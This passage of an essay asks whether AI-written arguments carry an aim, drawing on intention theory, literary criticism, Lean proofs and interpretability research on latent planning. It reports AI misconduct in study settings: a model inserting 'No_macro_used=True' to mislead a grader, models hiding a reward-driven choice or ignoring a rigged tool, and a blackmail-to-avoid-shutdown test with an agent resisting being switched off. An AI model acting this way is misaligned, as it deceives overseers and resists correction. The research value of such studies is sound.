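where U is how good things are for the agent and E is the average over what the agent thinks might happen. The left side is how well the agent expects to do. The right side is how well it would expect to do under the alternative if it got the outcomes in Y regardless. No smaller set may satisfy the inequality. Without that condition, Bob would count as intending to destroy the car, because guaranteeing both the money and the car's destruction also removes his reason for the fire.

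Now suppose an automatic grader approves the hospital memo only if it contains a caveat, and the model adds that the results may not apply to patients with kidney disease. Say approval is worth 1 to the model, and the caveat subtracts 0.1 because it makes the memo less persuasive. The model gets 0.9 with the caveat and 0 without it. If approval were guaranteed, the model would get 1 by leaving the caveat out and only 0.9 by including it. The model therefore included the caveat to satisfy the grader.

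Suppose instead that the model also assigns a value of 0.3 to doctors knowing about the kidney patients. Including the caveat is then worth 1 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 1.2. If approval is guaranteed, omitting the caveat is worth only 1, so the model keeps it. The model would omit it only if approval and the doctors' knowledge were both guaranteed, which would make omitting it worth 1.3. By the definition, the model intended both outcomes. So if the model omits the caveat when approval is guaranteed, it had included it to get the grader's approval, but if it keeps the caveat, approval may still have been part of the reason.

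Nobody can inspect a model's values directly like this, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition of intention, which tests whether the model's behaviour changes when the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always adapts optimally and chooses one policy over another only if the first is strictly better. Real models fit this description only approximately.

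They demonstrated the behavioural test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user to call for help. They also instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana", but continued if the user had said "apple".

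In a third demonstration, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test leads to the odd conclusion that GPT-4 had translated the instructions so that the user would learn to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, or that the name may have shifted its priority from being helpful to avoiding harm.

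The caveat test could mislead in the same way. A model told that the grader has already approved its memo may treat the job as finished and write something shorter, omitting the caveat along with much else. A careful tester would also try an assurance unrelated to the caveat, such as that the grader has approved the layout, and check that the memo still includes the caveat.

Even a clean result may not help someone who has only the memo. The grader appears nowhere in it, so a doctor would naturally take the caveat as a sign that the author had thought about kidney patients. The caveat has an aim, but the doctor can't work it out from the text and its ordinary context.

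### The aim of the person who asked

On the delegation view, the text's aim is the user's, expressed through the prompt and any corrections. People already treat a letter that a secretary drafts for a manager this way. The view requires no theory of machine minds, and it gives the reviewer a person to question.

The principal's aim can also reach parts of the text that the principal never thought about. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee. If it intends to bring the coffee, it also intends the necessary steps, such as getting beans and working the espresso machine. Likewise, if a hospital manager asks for a memo that will persuade the board, the model may add a comparison with an older drug because it is persuasive, and a reviewer can explain that choice by the manager's aim. But the robot's necessary steps also include resisting anyone who tries to switch it off, which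 a person who asked for coffee probably didn't want. Similarly, the manager might be horrified to discover that the model had served their aim by leaving out deaths that would make the memo less persuasive.

The main difficulty is that a two-line prompt leaves almost everything in a ten-page document undecided. Suppose the memo involves forty yes-or-no choices, such as whether to mention cost, and the prompt settles five of them. That leaves 2³⁵ (about 34 billion) versions that fit the prompt equally well. Most of the choices in the version the manager gets don't reflect anything she meant.

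Defenders of the delegation view can reply that people have always delegated like this, as Parliament did with its draftsman in *Inco Europe*. Such delegation works as long as whoever fills in the details does so to serve the principal's purpose. A draftsman is supposed to do this, but a model may also include details because such documents usually contain them.

Corrections help show what a user is aiming for, especially when they include reasons. If the manager says "Cut the section on enzymes", she settles only that choice, but if she adds "because the board aren't doctors", a reviewer can also work out what she would think of the chemical diagram, the untranslated Latin and the unexplained statistics. A reviewer may therefore learn more about her aim from a short record of corrections with reasons than from a long prompt.

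The manager could also read the finished memo and approve it. This makes her responsible for it, but she may not have intended every detail. Suppose the memo's recommended deadline for withdrawing the drug is 30 days on page two and 90 days on page nine, and the manager skimmed past both figures. She clearly wants the drug withdrawn, but either deadline fits that aim. If the reviewer asks which she meant, she can choose one, but she would be deciding for the first time. A reviewer who changes 90 to 30 because it sounds more decisive has set the hospital's policy without asking anyone.

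## The view that an argument can be judged without its author

Some people would judge every argument only by what is on the page. For example, if a memo gives a deadline of 30 days on page two and 90 days on page nine, it contradicts itself whoever wrote it, and a reviewer can report that without asking which deadline was meant. If they are right, reviewers can do their job without knowing whether models have aims.

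### The intentional fallacy

The best-known case for ignoring authors comes from literary criticism. In *The Intentional Fallacy* (1954, first published in 1946), Wimsatt and Beardsley held that an author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging a work. They asked how a critic would find out what a poet was trying to do. If the poet succeeded, the poem shows it, but if the poet failed, the poem is poor evidence of the attempt, and the critic has to search letters and diaries for a plan the poem didn't carry out.

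Wimsatt and Beardsley thought a poem belongs to the public because its language does. Grammar, dictionaries and other literature are evidence of what it means, but what the poet told a friend generally isn't. In one of John Donne's poems, the "moving of th'earth" brings harm and fear. A critic who knew that Donne had read Kepler and Galileo took this to be the earth's motion around the sun. Wimsatt and Beardsley thought it was an earthquake, because the earth's orbit is smooth and in Donne's next line people reckon what the movement "did and meant", as they would after it was over. They applied the same view to T. S. Eliot, who was still alive. They thought a critic who wonders whether Eliot's mermaids allude to Donne's shouldn't ask him, because his answer would have nothing to do with the poem.

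Beardsley later argued that a text can have a meaning even if no author gave it one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Beardsley's Aesthetics* recounts his example of a printer's error that left a man arguing with "righteous indigestion". Nobody meant "indigestion", but readers understand it. His critics reply that the example shows that meaning and intention can differ, but not that intention is irrelevant. They add that people count such accidents as texts only because they resemble normal ones. The example also makes the view harder to extend to reviewing, because a reader who wants to know how the man argued will change the word back to "indignation", based on what the author meant.

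Wimsatt and Beardsley exempted "practical messages" from this view. Such messages, they said, "are successful if and only if we correctly infer the intention". A memo about a drug is surely a practical message, so their essay doesn't directly support reviewing one without regard to its author.

Applying the view to arguments requires a separate reason, and there is a fairly good one. An argument conveys a claim and offers support for it. Conveying the claim can fail if the reader misunderstands the writer, but whether the support is good doesn't depend on what the writer hoped.

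### Why a checked proof needs no author

The reason is strongest for *valid* arguments, in which the conclusion can't be false if the premises are true. If Al is older than Bill and Bill is older than Charlie, then Al is older than Charlie. A reader can check that this follows without knowing who said it or why.

Mathematicians can now have a computer check much longer arguments. They write every step in Lean, a programming language for proofs, so that a program can test it against fixed rules. In August 2026, agents running Anthropic's model Claude used Lean to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof took eleven days and about 13 million lines. The agents built on libraries that people had written, but the only Lean that people wrote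 during the run was the one-line statement of the theorem.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, was leading a project to do the same thing. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reported that he compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool on it. He didn't have to ask the agents what they had been trying to do, and they weren't always sure themselves. About five hours after they had finished one major step, Claude reread it to work out which of the mathematician Barry Mazur's arguments it had followed, but the step was already correct before Claude knew.

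A reader still has to check which statement the computer verified. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that a comparison program confirmed that the theorem matched the statement in Lean's community library. OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, many with Lean code. But around 38 of 290 theorems had code that did not state the paper's main result, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always stated the main result.

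The checker can also be at fault. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a few lines of nonsense that Lean appeared to accept as a proof, because two of its ways of evaluating a piece of text disagreed. Anyone who used Lean to list the proof's assumptions would have seen an extra one. A reader who relies on a checked proof is therefore trusting the checker and its settings instead of the author.

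A reader can do all this without a theory of what the author had in mind. But a commenter on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) pointed out that formal checking doesn't answer "did I write down the right thing?" Everyone agrees on the statement of Fermat's theorem, but if a hospital wants to prove that its software follows its rules on who may see patients' records, the right thing to write down is whatever the hospital wanted, and somebody has to find that out.

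### One argument, two missing premises

Outside mathematics, writers leave out much of what their conclusions depend on. Suppose a company sells a hospital a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines. Its report contains this argument:

> In 3,000 test conversations, the chatbot never recommended a dangerous dose. Therefore, the chatbot is safe.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the test result alone. Burke (1985), in *Unstated Premises*, borrows a useful distinction from Robert Ennis between a "back-up", which supports a stated premise, and a "gap-filler", which connects the premises to the conclusion. That the testers could recognise a dangerous dose is a back-up. The reviewer here needs a gap-filler, and at least two would do:

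- The "never" premise: a chatbot that never does something in testing will never do it in use, so it is safe.
- The "pharmacist" premise: the test conversations were a random sample of the kind patients will have, a pharmacist will check every dose, and under those conditions a chatbot that fails less than once in a thousand conversations is safe enough.

The "never" premise is false. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose once in 2,000 conversations has about a 22 percent chance of completing the test without recommending one ((1 − 1/2,000)³⁰⁰⁰). The "pharmacist" premise is defensible. A chatbot that failed once in 1,000 conversations would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so the result is good evidence that this one fails less often than that. The hospital can find out whether the sample was random and whether a pharmacist will be there.

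The reviewer has to choose between the premises because the hospital would act differently on each. The hospital could stop having a pharmacist check the doses if it accepted the "never" premise. Under the "pharmacist" premise, it would have to keep those checks and would need new tests before using the chatbot on the children's ward.

In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, the philosopher Trudy Govier points out that a critic can make any argument valid by adding "if the premises are true, then so is the conclusion". Completing the argument this way doesn't help the reviewer, because the added premise would be "if the chatbot passed 3,000 tests, it is safe", which is exactly what the reviewer was unsure about. Govier also denies that every good argument has to be valid, so a reviewer could instead treat the test result as evidence that makes the conclusion likely, without adding a premise.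 But the reviewer would still have to decide whether "safe" means that the chatbot never fails or fails rarely enough for a pharmacist to cope.

### Three ways to choose

One way to choose is to guess what the author meant. If the report later promises savings on pharmacists, the company was probably relying on the "never" premise. If it has a page on how the testers sampled conversations, the "pharmacist" premise is more likely. Wimsatt and Beardsley could accept much of this, since the evidence is in the report. They would disagree with a reviewer who phoned the company to ask. For a practical message, phoning seems sensible to me, though the answer doesn't fix the report for its next reader. And if a model wrote the argument because safety reports usually contain one like it, there may be no fact about which premise the model relied on.

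A reviewer can also take the strongest version that the text allows, which here means the "pharmacist" premise unless the report rules it out. Philosophers call this charity, and its more ambitious form is steelmanning. Charity seems to suit model text because it doesn't require an author, but Govier objects that a clear and convincing reconstruction may not be an accurate one. The reviewer may approve the "pharmacist" version while the hospital reads the same report and dismisses the pharmacist. *Enthymemes* (Paglieri and Woods, 2010) gives charity a smaller role and parsimony a larger one. If parsimony means adding as little as possible, it is no safer here, because it favors the shorter "never" premise.

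Govier thinks the right choice depends partly on why the critic is reading. A critic who only wants to know whether the chatbot is safe can use the best argument available, wherever it came from, but one who has to decide whether the company's reasoning is trustworthy needs the argument the company relied on.

Finally, instead of choosing, the reviewer can ask for the premise in writing. This is more consistent than guessing with the view that authors don't matter, because the reply is new text that anyone can judge. It makes no difference whether the company had the premise in mind all along or thought of it that morning.

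However much of an argument is written down, there is always more to add. When Govier tried to make two short steps about the history of chemistry airtight, she soon needed premises such as that no two sets of common-sense beliefs are identical unless people created them at the same time. She called a reconstruction with seven or more such additions a "critical and pedagogic monster". In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll that she discusses, the process never ends. The Tortoise accepts A and B, and accepts that if A and B are true then so is Z, but won't conclude Z until Achilles writes down that these premises together imply Z. Once he has, the Tortoise asks him to write down that the longer list implies Z too. At some point people have to use a rule of inference without stating it as a premise.

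Mathematicians avoid the regress by agreeing on the rules in advance, but even then writing everything down used to be prohibitively slow. Cook quotes a 2005 estimate of 40 hours for one page of an undergraduate textbook, and supposes that a page of research takes 20 times as long. At that rate, writing everything down for OpenAI's 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, would have taken 166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours, whereas OpenAI did it in 17 hours.

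A model could presumably write out the premises of a safety report even faster, but that wouldn't save the reader time. A program checks a Lean proof, so nobody has to read the 13 million lines. No program can certify a premise such as that 3,000 test conversations were typical of what frightened patients will ask at night, so if the model supplies fifty premises, the hospital has to investigate each of them.

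A sensible reviewer would ask only for the premises that the decision depends on. In a two-sentence argument, the reviewer can easily find these from the hospital's needs, without thinking about the company's aims. A 200-page report has far more gaps than anyone can ask about, so the reviewer again has to guess the author's aim to pick out the ones that matter.

### Where the three views part

The views lead to different predictions about what researchers and reviewers will find. People who think authors don't matter mostly predict that information about the author will make no difference. A result that supports this prediction can also be compatible with either of the other views about what is inside the model.

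| Question | Favours "there is nobody behind the text" | Favours "the text carries an aim" | Favours "the author doesn't matter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a model plan a document before writing it? | The activations contain no sign of the conclusion until the model is about to write it. | The conclusion is there early, and altering it changes the argument that leads up to it. | Reviewers who know the plan find no faults that others miss. |
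| Does the structure of an argument show an aim? | The reasons sit side by side, and many could go without affecting the conclusion. | The parts work together, and separate readers agree on what each is for. | Readers assess the support equally well even when they disagree about the aim. |
| Do editors find an aim when they revise? | Editors have to supply the point themselves, and they supply different ones. | Editors working separately recover the same point. | Editors who just build the strongest argument do as well as those who look for the intended one. |
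| Can the model defend its text? | Its answers sound good but conflict with the text or with each other. | Its answers fit the text and predict which changes it will accept. | Another model, given only the text, answers just as usefully. |
| Do reviewers do worse without an author? | They miss more faults in model text than in equally good human text, because they assume an aim that isn't there. | They do as well with model text as with human text, and guessing the aim helps with both. | They do equally well with both, without guessing at an aim, if the important premises are on the page. |

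## Whether models plan a document before writing it

A model that writes ten pages urging a hospital to stop using a drug may have reached that recommendation before writing the first word, or only on page six. The finished pages could be identical either way, so researchers look for the difference in the model's activations.

Studies of whether models plan use two standards of evidence. By the weaker standard, a model plans if someone can predict its later text from its activations. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) adopt this standard in *Parascopes* to avoid arguing about what planning is. By the stricter standard, something in the activations has to cause the later text.

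Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue for the stricter standard. They imagine a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Researchers could probably predict many of its later numbers from its activations, even though the model only has to add two each time and needs no plan. Researchers usually make such predictions with a *probe*, a small program trained to read one kind of information from the activations, but probes sometimes find information that the model never uses.

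Hanna and Ameisen define *latent planning* as having two parts. A model plans forward if its internal representation of a word or concept causes it to write that word or concept at least two tokens later. It plans backward if the representation also causes it to write a lead-up that suits the word. For example, a model might complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". If a representation of "accountant" caused it to write "an" instead of "a", it planned backward from the noun to the article. By contrast, a model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, and this may cause it to write "Austin" two words later. But it would have written "is" whatever the capital was, so it would be planning only forward.

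Backward planning matters more to a reviewer because an aim is supposed to explain why the parts of a text are there. If a model chose its conclusion at the start but wrote the preceding pages without regard to it, the conclusion would not explain why those pages contain what they do.

### Planning one word

Hanna and Ameisen tested the choice of article in Qwen-3, a family of openly available models. The five they examined most closely have between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters. All five usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The two smallest wrote "a" every time, and only the largest got "an" right in more than 80 percent of cases. The smaller models could choose the wrong word even when they had worked out what was coming. In a similar test about dogs leaving a group, they could calculate that one dog remained and still write "there are 1 dog".

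To look for a cause, Hanna and Ameisen split the activations into *features*, components that ideally each respond to a single concept. Features for accounting were active before the model wrote "a" or "an". Switching off such features made the models worse at choosing "an". Where a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features by five often corrected it. Neither change had much effect where "a" was right, presumably because the models write "a" by default.

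A sceptic could object that "an accountant" is practically one long word to the model, so writing "an" only begins that word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also plan when they write "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1" is much less likely to work as a single word. This is a good reply, but the plan still reaches only one word past the verb.

### Planning a rhyme

Rhymes require a model to look further ahead. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the first study of how models plan them, in which Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found a representation of "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When they suppressed it, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which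 no longer contains a comparison, so the planned word had affected the words before it. When they inserted "green", the model ended the line with that word instead of a rhyme.

These results meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. But Maar and colleagues point out that the results come from a small number of examples in one closed model, which outsiders can't check.

Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in Qwen-3. They had the models complete 985 couplets, and the 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60 percent of the time. They then suppressed the features for the first line's rhyme and boosted those for another rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases, so they were planning forward.

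To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen cut the last word from the lines the models had written under the new rhyme's influence, then had the models finish them while still pushing them towards that rhyme. The models reached it no more often than when they finished lines written for the old rhyme. The intervention had changed the middle of the line without making the new rhyme easier to reach. Typically, a model began the second line with little planning. Near the end, features that detect the end of a line of verse became active, and the model attended back to the sound it had to match. In a few couplets, the larger models represented a specific word early enough to set up a short phrase, such as "in the night".

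Maar and colleagues report planning in all 23 open models they tested, including some with only a billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over many lines that rhyme with "sick", did the same for "pain", and added the difference to the activations at a single token at the end of a new first line. This usually changed the rhyme, and often the words before it. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards a rhyme in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also removed the couplet's first line and last word and asked the models to complete what was left. The models supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance.

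The two groups disagree partly because they use different standards for what counts as planning. Almost anyone would expect "light" after "bathed in a golden", so a model can pass Maar and colleagues' test by choosing only the last few words to set up the rhyme. In Gemma 2 9B, the components that carried the rhyme usually mattered only towards the end of the line. Both sets of results fit a model that plans a phrase but not a whole line.

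Maar and colleagues' most reliable intervention also targeted the word the new line had to rhyme with. Making a model's representation of "wing" more like its representation of "height" is close to changing the prompt, so it doesn't show that the model had already planned anything. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked instead at the line break, after the model has read the first line but before it writes the second. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations there.

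Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the model then used the second couplet's rhyme up to 63 percent of the time, though with only five pairs of prompts, the true figure could plausibly be between 48 and 78 percent. Most of the effect ran through five attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement did almost nothing, because those models kept drawing on the last word of the first line as they wrote. Their rhyme could be decoded at the line break but had almost no influence from there, which is why Hanna and Ameisen distrust decoding.

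Ma and Rui found less evidence of planning in ordinary prose. Their probes, trained on general text, predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than guessing from word frequency alone.

### Planning a paragraph or an outline

A writer can know that the next paragraph is about dosage without knowing its eighth word. Pochinkov and colleagues therefore tried to decode the gist of a paragraph. They took the activations of Llama 3.2 3B at the blank line before each paragraph, converted them into a numerical summary of the paragraph's meaning, and had another program turn the summary into text. Then they scored how similar this text was to the paragraph the model really wrote:

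| What the text came from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| No information about the document | 0.20 |
| The first five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| The activations before the paragraph | 0.55 |
| The whole document so far, with the model writing the paragraph again | 0.82 |

The activations were therefore about as informative as the paragraph's first five tokens. They conveyed the subject better than the details. The decoded text was at least in a related general domain 76 percent of the time, but only 3 percent of it shared details with some supporting facts. Another method, which put the activations into a copy of the model with no other context and let it continue, did better on those details (15 percent) but worse on the subject (43 percent).

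Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to decode an outline of the whole document from the activations just after the prompt. The decoded outline matched the document's subject at least slightly 61 percent of the time, but overlapped even minimally in detail only 24 percent of the time. The subject matches may have little to do with planning, since a prompt usually specifies the subject.

Pochinkov and colleagues got a similar result with Gemma 2 9B, which wrote pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics such as blockchain and Mayan architecture. Text decoded from the model's activations had an average similarity to the second paragraph of 0.12 shortly before the break between paragraphs and 0.48 at the break. They call the model "relatively myopic", but acknowledge that their methods could miss a plan stored in a form they can't read, and that a powerful enough probe could infer a plan that isn't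 there.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoid that second problem by not training a probe to predict the text. They compress blocks of activations into codes and measure how much a code A for the text so far reveals about a code B for the text to come:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

The measure is zero if the codes are unrelated and grows as knowing one narrows down the other. Across path-finding problems, an artificial grammar and natural text, the models' activations carried information about distant tokens when the task required it, but mostly about the next token when local syntax was enough. A model that looks only a few words ahead in a couplet might therefore look further ahead when a task requires it. The measure can't show whether the information has any effect, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use it only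 to compare cases.

### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to get descriptions of activations in ordinary English. They start with two extra copies of the model they want to study. One copy learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to turn the description back into an activation. Training reduces the average of

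‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

where h is the original activation, V(h) is the description and R(V(h)) is the activation rebuilt from it. If the second copy can rebuild the activation accurately, the description must contain much of the information in it. Nothing in the formula requires readable English, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries of ordinary text.

Researchers tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 with the couplet about the carrot. The description of the model's activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then rebuilt an activation from the original description and another from the edited one, and added the difference to the model's own activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some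 results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Another experiment came closer to changing an aim. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the developer's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, the model gave odd numbers more often. The edit apparently worked by changing which numbers the model took to be rewarded, whereas in the "mouse" experiment the researchers had inserted the answer they wanted.

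The descriptions can also suggest an aim that a reader would miss. Developers told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer code. It used one anyway and added a line to its script that read "No_macro_used=True". According to the descriptions, the model included the line to mislead whoever would grade the script. A reader with only the script could easily take the line for an honest label.

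These descriptions are sometimes wrong. The one for the carrot couplet quoted a phrase about a white jacket that isn't in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that anyone can catch such an error by checking the original text, but that false claims about a model's reasoning are harder to catch. The researchers therefore trust general themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens. The method also generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, so applying it to every token of a long document is impractical.

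### Reading the words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic published a cheaper method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A model processes each token through a series of layers, and the *Jacobian lens* lists the words that an activation in a middle layer makes the model more likely to say, now or later. To build it, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in that activation would alter the final layer at the same token and at every later one. They average this over a thousand prompts:

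J = average of ∂h(final layer, token t′) / ∂h(middle layer, token t), for t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The averaging is meant to pick out a general readiness to output "fight" rather than the activation's effect in one prompt.

Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of that line. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, from "coming" to "morning", so the model was planning backward from the rhyme, though the example shows this affecting only one word.

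In a broader experiment, the researchers removed the ten strongest words the lens found at each token, except any the model was about to write. The model still wrote fluently and could classify a review as positive or negative. But it became much worse at summarising, writing sonnets and answering questions that needed two steps of reasoning, and fell well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In ordinary documents, it mainly failed at predictions that depended on an overall sense of the passage, such as the topic of a clinical paper, and wrote something plausible and generic instead.

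The altered model can do little more than produce locally fluent text. The intact model must be using more than the last few words when it summarises a paper, but information about a paper's topic is not the same as a thesis about it.

The lens can't reveal a thesis, because it gives only a list of single tokens without the relations between them. A list containing "drug", "deaths" and "stop" would fit equally well with a memo arguing that the hospital should stop the drug because of the deaths and one arguing that the drug will stop the deaths. The researchers also warn that well-practised behaviour may not show up in the lens.

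A word on the list also doesn't mean that the model will act on it. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and the lens showed "leverage" and "threatening" before the model had written anything. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 ordinary runs, and in 13 of 180 runs when the researchers suppressed its recognition that the scenario was a test. In the ordinary runs, the words may have reflected an option that the model rejected, though The Next Web's *Anthropic built a tool that reads Claude’s unspoken thoughts* said the tool "reads Claude plotting blackmail before it types a single character". The lens also gives only a partial view, according to Tom McGrath, chief scientist at the interpretability company Goodfire.

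### From a planned word to a planned argument

Planning is harder to detect in an argument than in a rhyme. A rhyme is one word in a predictable place, whereas an argument is a set of claims that support one another, and its conclusion can appear anywhere and be worded in many ways. To show that a model had planned the hospital memo, researchers would have to find a representation of "stop using the drug" in the model before it wrote the first sentence, replace it with "keep using the drug", and check whether the model then cited different trials and answered different objections. If only the final recommendation changed, the model would have planned forward but not backward, meaning that it chose the recommendation in advance without building the argument around it. Researchers did not run this test on an argument in any of these experiments.

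Maar and colleagues mention a result that comes closer to showing document planning. When Turpin and colleagues (2023) pushed models towards wrong answers, the models often wrote reasoning that rationalised those answers. Maar and colleagues infer that a model must have already selected the answer before it wrote the reasoning. That may be right, but the model could also have responded to the misleading prompt afresh at each step, as Qwen3 and Llama kept going back to the last word of the first line.

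This alternative matters because a prompt often contains the thesis. If the hospital manager asks for a memo against the drug, the model can attend to her request at every token and doesn't need to store the conclusion anywhere else. Researchers might then find no latent plan, even though every paragraph could be there to make the case against the drug. The lack of a latent plan would be more worrying if she had asked an open question, such as what the hospital should do about the drug. The model would then have to reach its thesis partway through writing, and a reviewer couldn't explain the earlier pages by a conclusion that didn't exist when they were written.

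Another reason for caution is that most of the detailed evidence comes from open models with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters, which are far less capable than today's leading systems. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size, and they suggest that small models do so little of it because the first stage of training barely penalizes a failure to plan. That stage uses existing text, so a model that fails to predict "an" is still given it before predicting the next word. Reinforcement learning, in which a model has to continue from its own words, may encourage more planning.

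Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme at the line break and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did not, so size isn't the only factor. The Claude experiments involve more capable models, but their direct evidence of planned wording still comes mainly from couplets. They make it hard to argue that models never plan past the next word, but they don't establish that a model writing the first page of a ten-page report has already planned its conclusion.

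### Outlines that models write down

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and it can include an outline. The model can then refer to the outline at every later token, as it can to a thesis in the prompt. Experiments with the Jacobian lens suggest that written notes can partly replace internal ones. When the researchers removed the strongest words from Sonnet 4.5's activations, its performance on mathematical word problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once.

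But a model doesn't always follow the text in its context. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and relied on that. Anyone who saw only the request and the reply would have thought the answer came from the tool. Claude Haiku 4.5's wrong answer about 3 + 5, described earlier, also contradicted its own chain of thought.

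Neither case involved an outline for a long document, so they show that a model can ignore relevant text, but not how often it would ignore an outline. Researchers could test this without looking at activations. They could take a model's outline for the hospital memo, change its third point from "the deaths are probably due to the drug" to "the deaths are probably due to chance", and have the model write several memos from each version. If the model bases its argument on the outline, the change should also affect the recommendation and the reply to doctors who like the drug. If only the third section changes, the model is using the outline as a list of topics, and a reviewer couldn't safely rely on it to decide what the other sections were meant to show.

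## What argument analysis shows about model essays

Readers can also look for an aim in the finished text by analysing its argument. An *argument map* is a diagram of a text's main claim and the reasons given for it, showing which claim each reason supports or attacks. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates these maps automatically and includes undercuts, which are objections to the step from a reason to a claim. If someone concludes that a car was red because a witness said so, "The car was blue" attacks the conclusion, while "The street was dark" undercuts the step.

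To draw a map, a reader first finds the main claim, which the rest of the text should support. The reader then writes out each reason separately and draws an arrow from it to the main claim or to another reason it supports. Crossing out the reasons one at a time shows which are *load-bearing claims*, those whose failure would leave the main claim unsupported. A reason with no path of arrows to the main claim does not support it.

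Suppose the manager of a clinic receives this memo:

> The clinic should phone patients before their appointments instead of texting them. Patients missed 4,000 appointments last year, and each one wasted a doctor's time. In a trial in March, patients who got a text missed 11 percent of their appointments, and patients who got a call missed 6 percent. Missed appointments also have deeper causes. Of the patients who missed one after a text, three quarters told us that they had remembered it but couldn't get to the clinic. The last bus leaves at four o'clock, and patients miss late appointments twice as often as morning ones. The clinic has served the town since 1962, and its patients deserve better.

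The memo is locally fluent, and a busy manager might finish it thinking that its author had made the case for phoning twice. The map looks like this:

- **Main claim:** the clinic should phone patients instead of texting them.
  - Missed appointments waste doctors' time.
  - Patients missed fewer appointments after a call than after a text (load-bearing).
- **A claim the memo never states:** the clinic should give patients who come by bus earlier appointments.
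  - Three quarters of those who missed an appointment remembered it but couldn't get there.
  - The last bus leaves at four, and patients miss more late appointments.
- **Supports neither:** the clinic has served the town since 1962.

The wasted time is a reason to do something about missed appointments, but only the trial supports phoning patients. If the staff had mostly phoned patients with morning appointments, the trial would be worthless and the main claim would have no support.

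The map also puts side by side two figures that are a paragraph apart in the memo. If three quarters of the patients remembered their appointments, a better reminder could have helped only the other quarter, which would have cut the rate from 11 percent to a little over 8. In the trial, the rate was 6 percent. Perhaps the callers also rearranged appointments, or some patients were embarrassed to admit that they forgot.

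The manager still can't tell from the map how to repair the memo. If the author wanted the clinic to phone patients, the second section is an objection the memo needs to answer. If the author wanted fewer missed appointments by any means, the second section belongs and the opening sentence is too narrow. If a model added the second section because memos about a problem usually go on to discuss its causes, there may be no intended version to restore.

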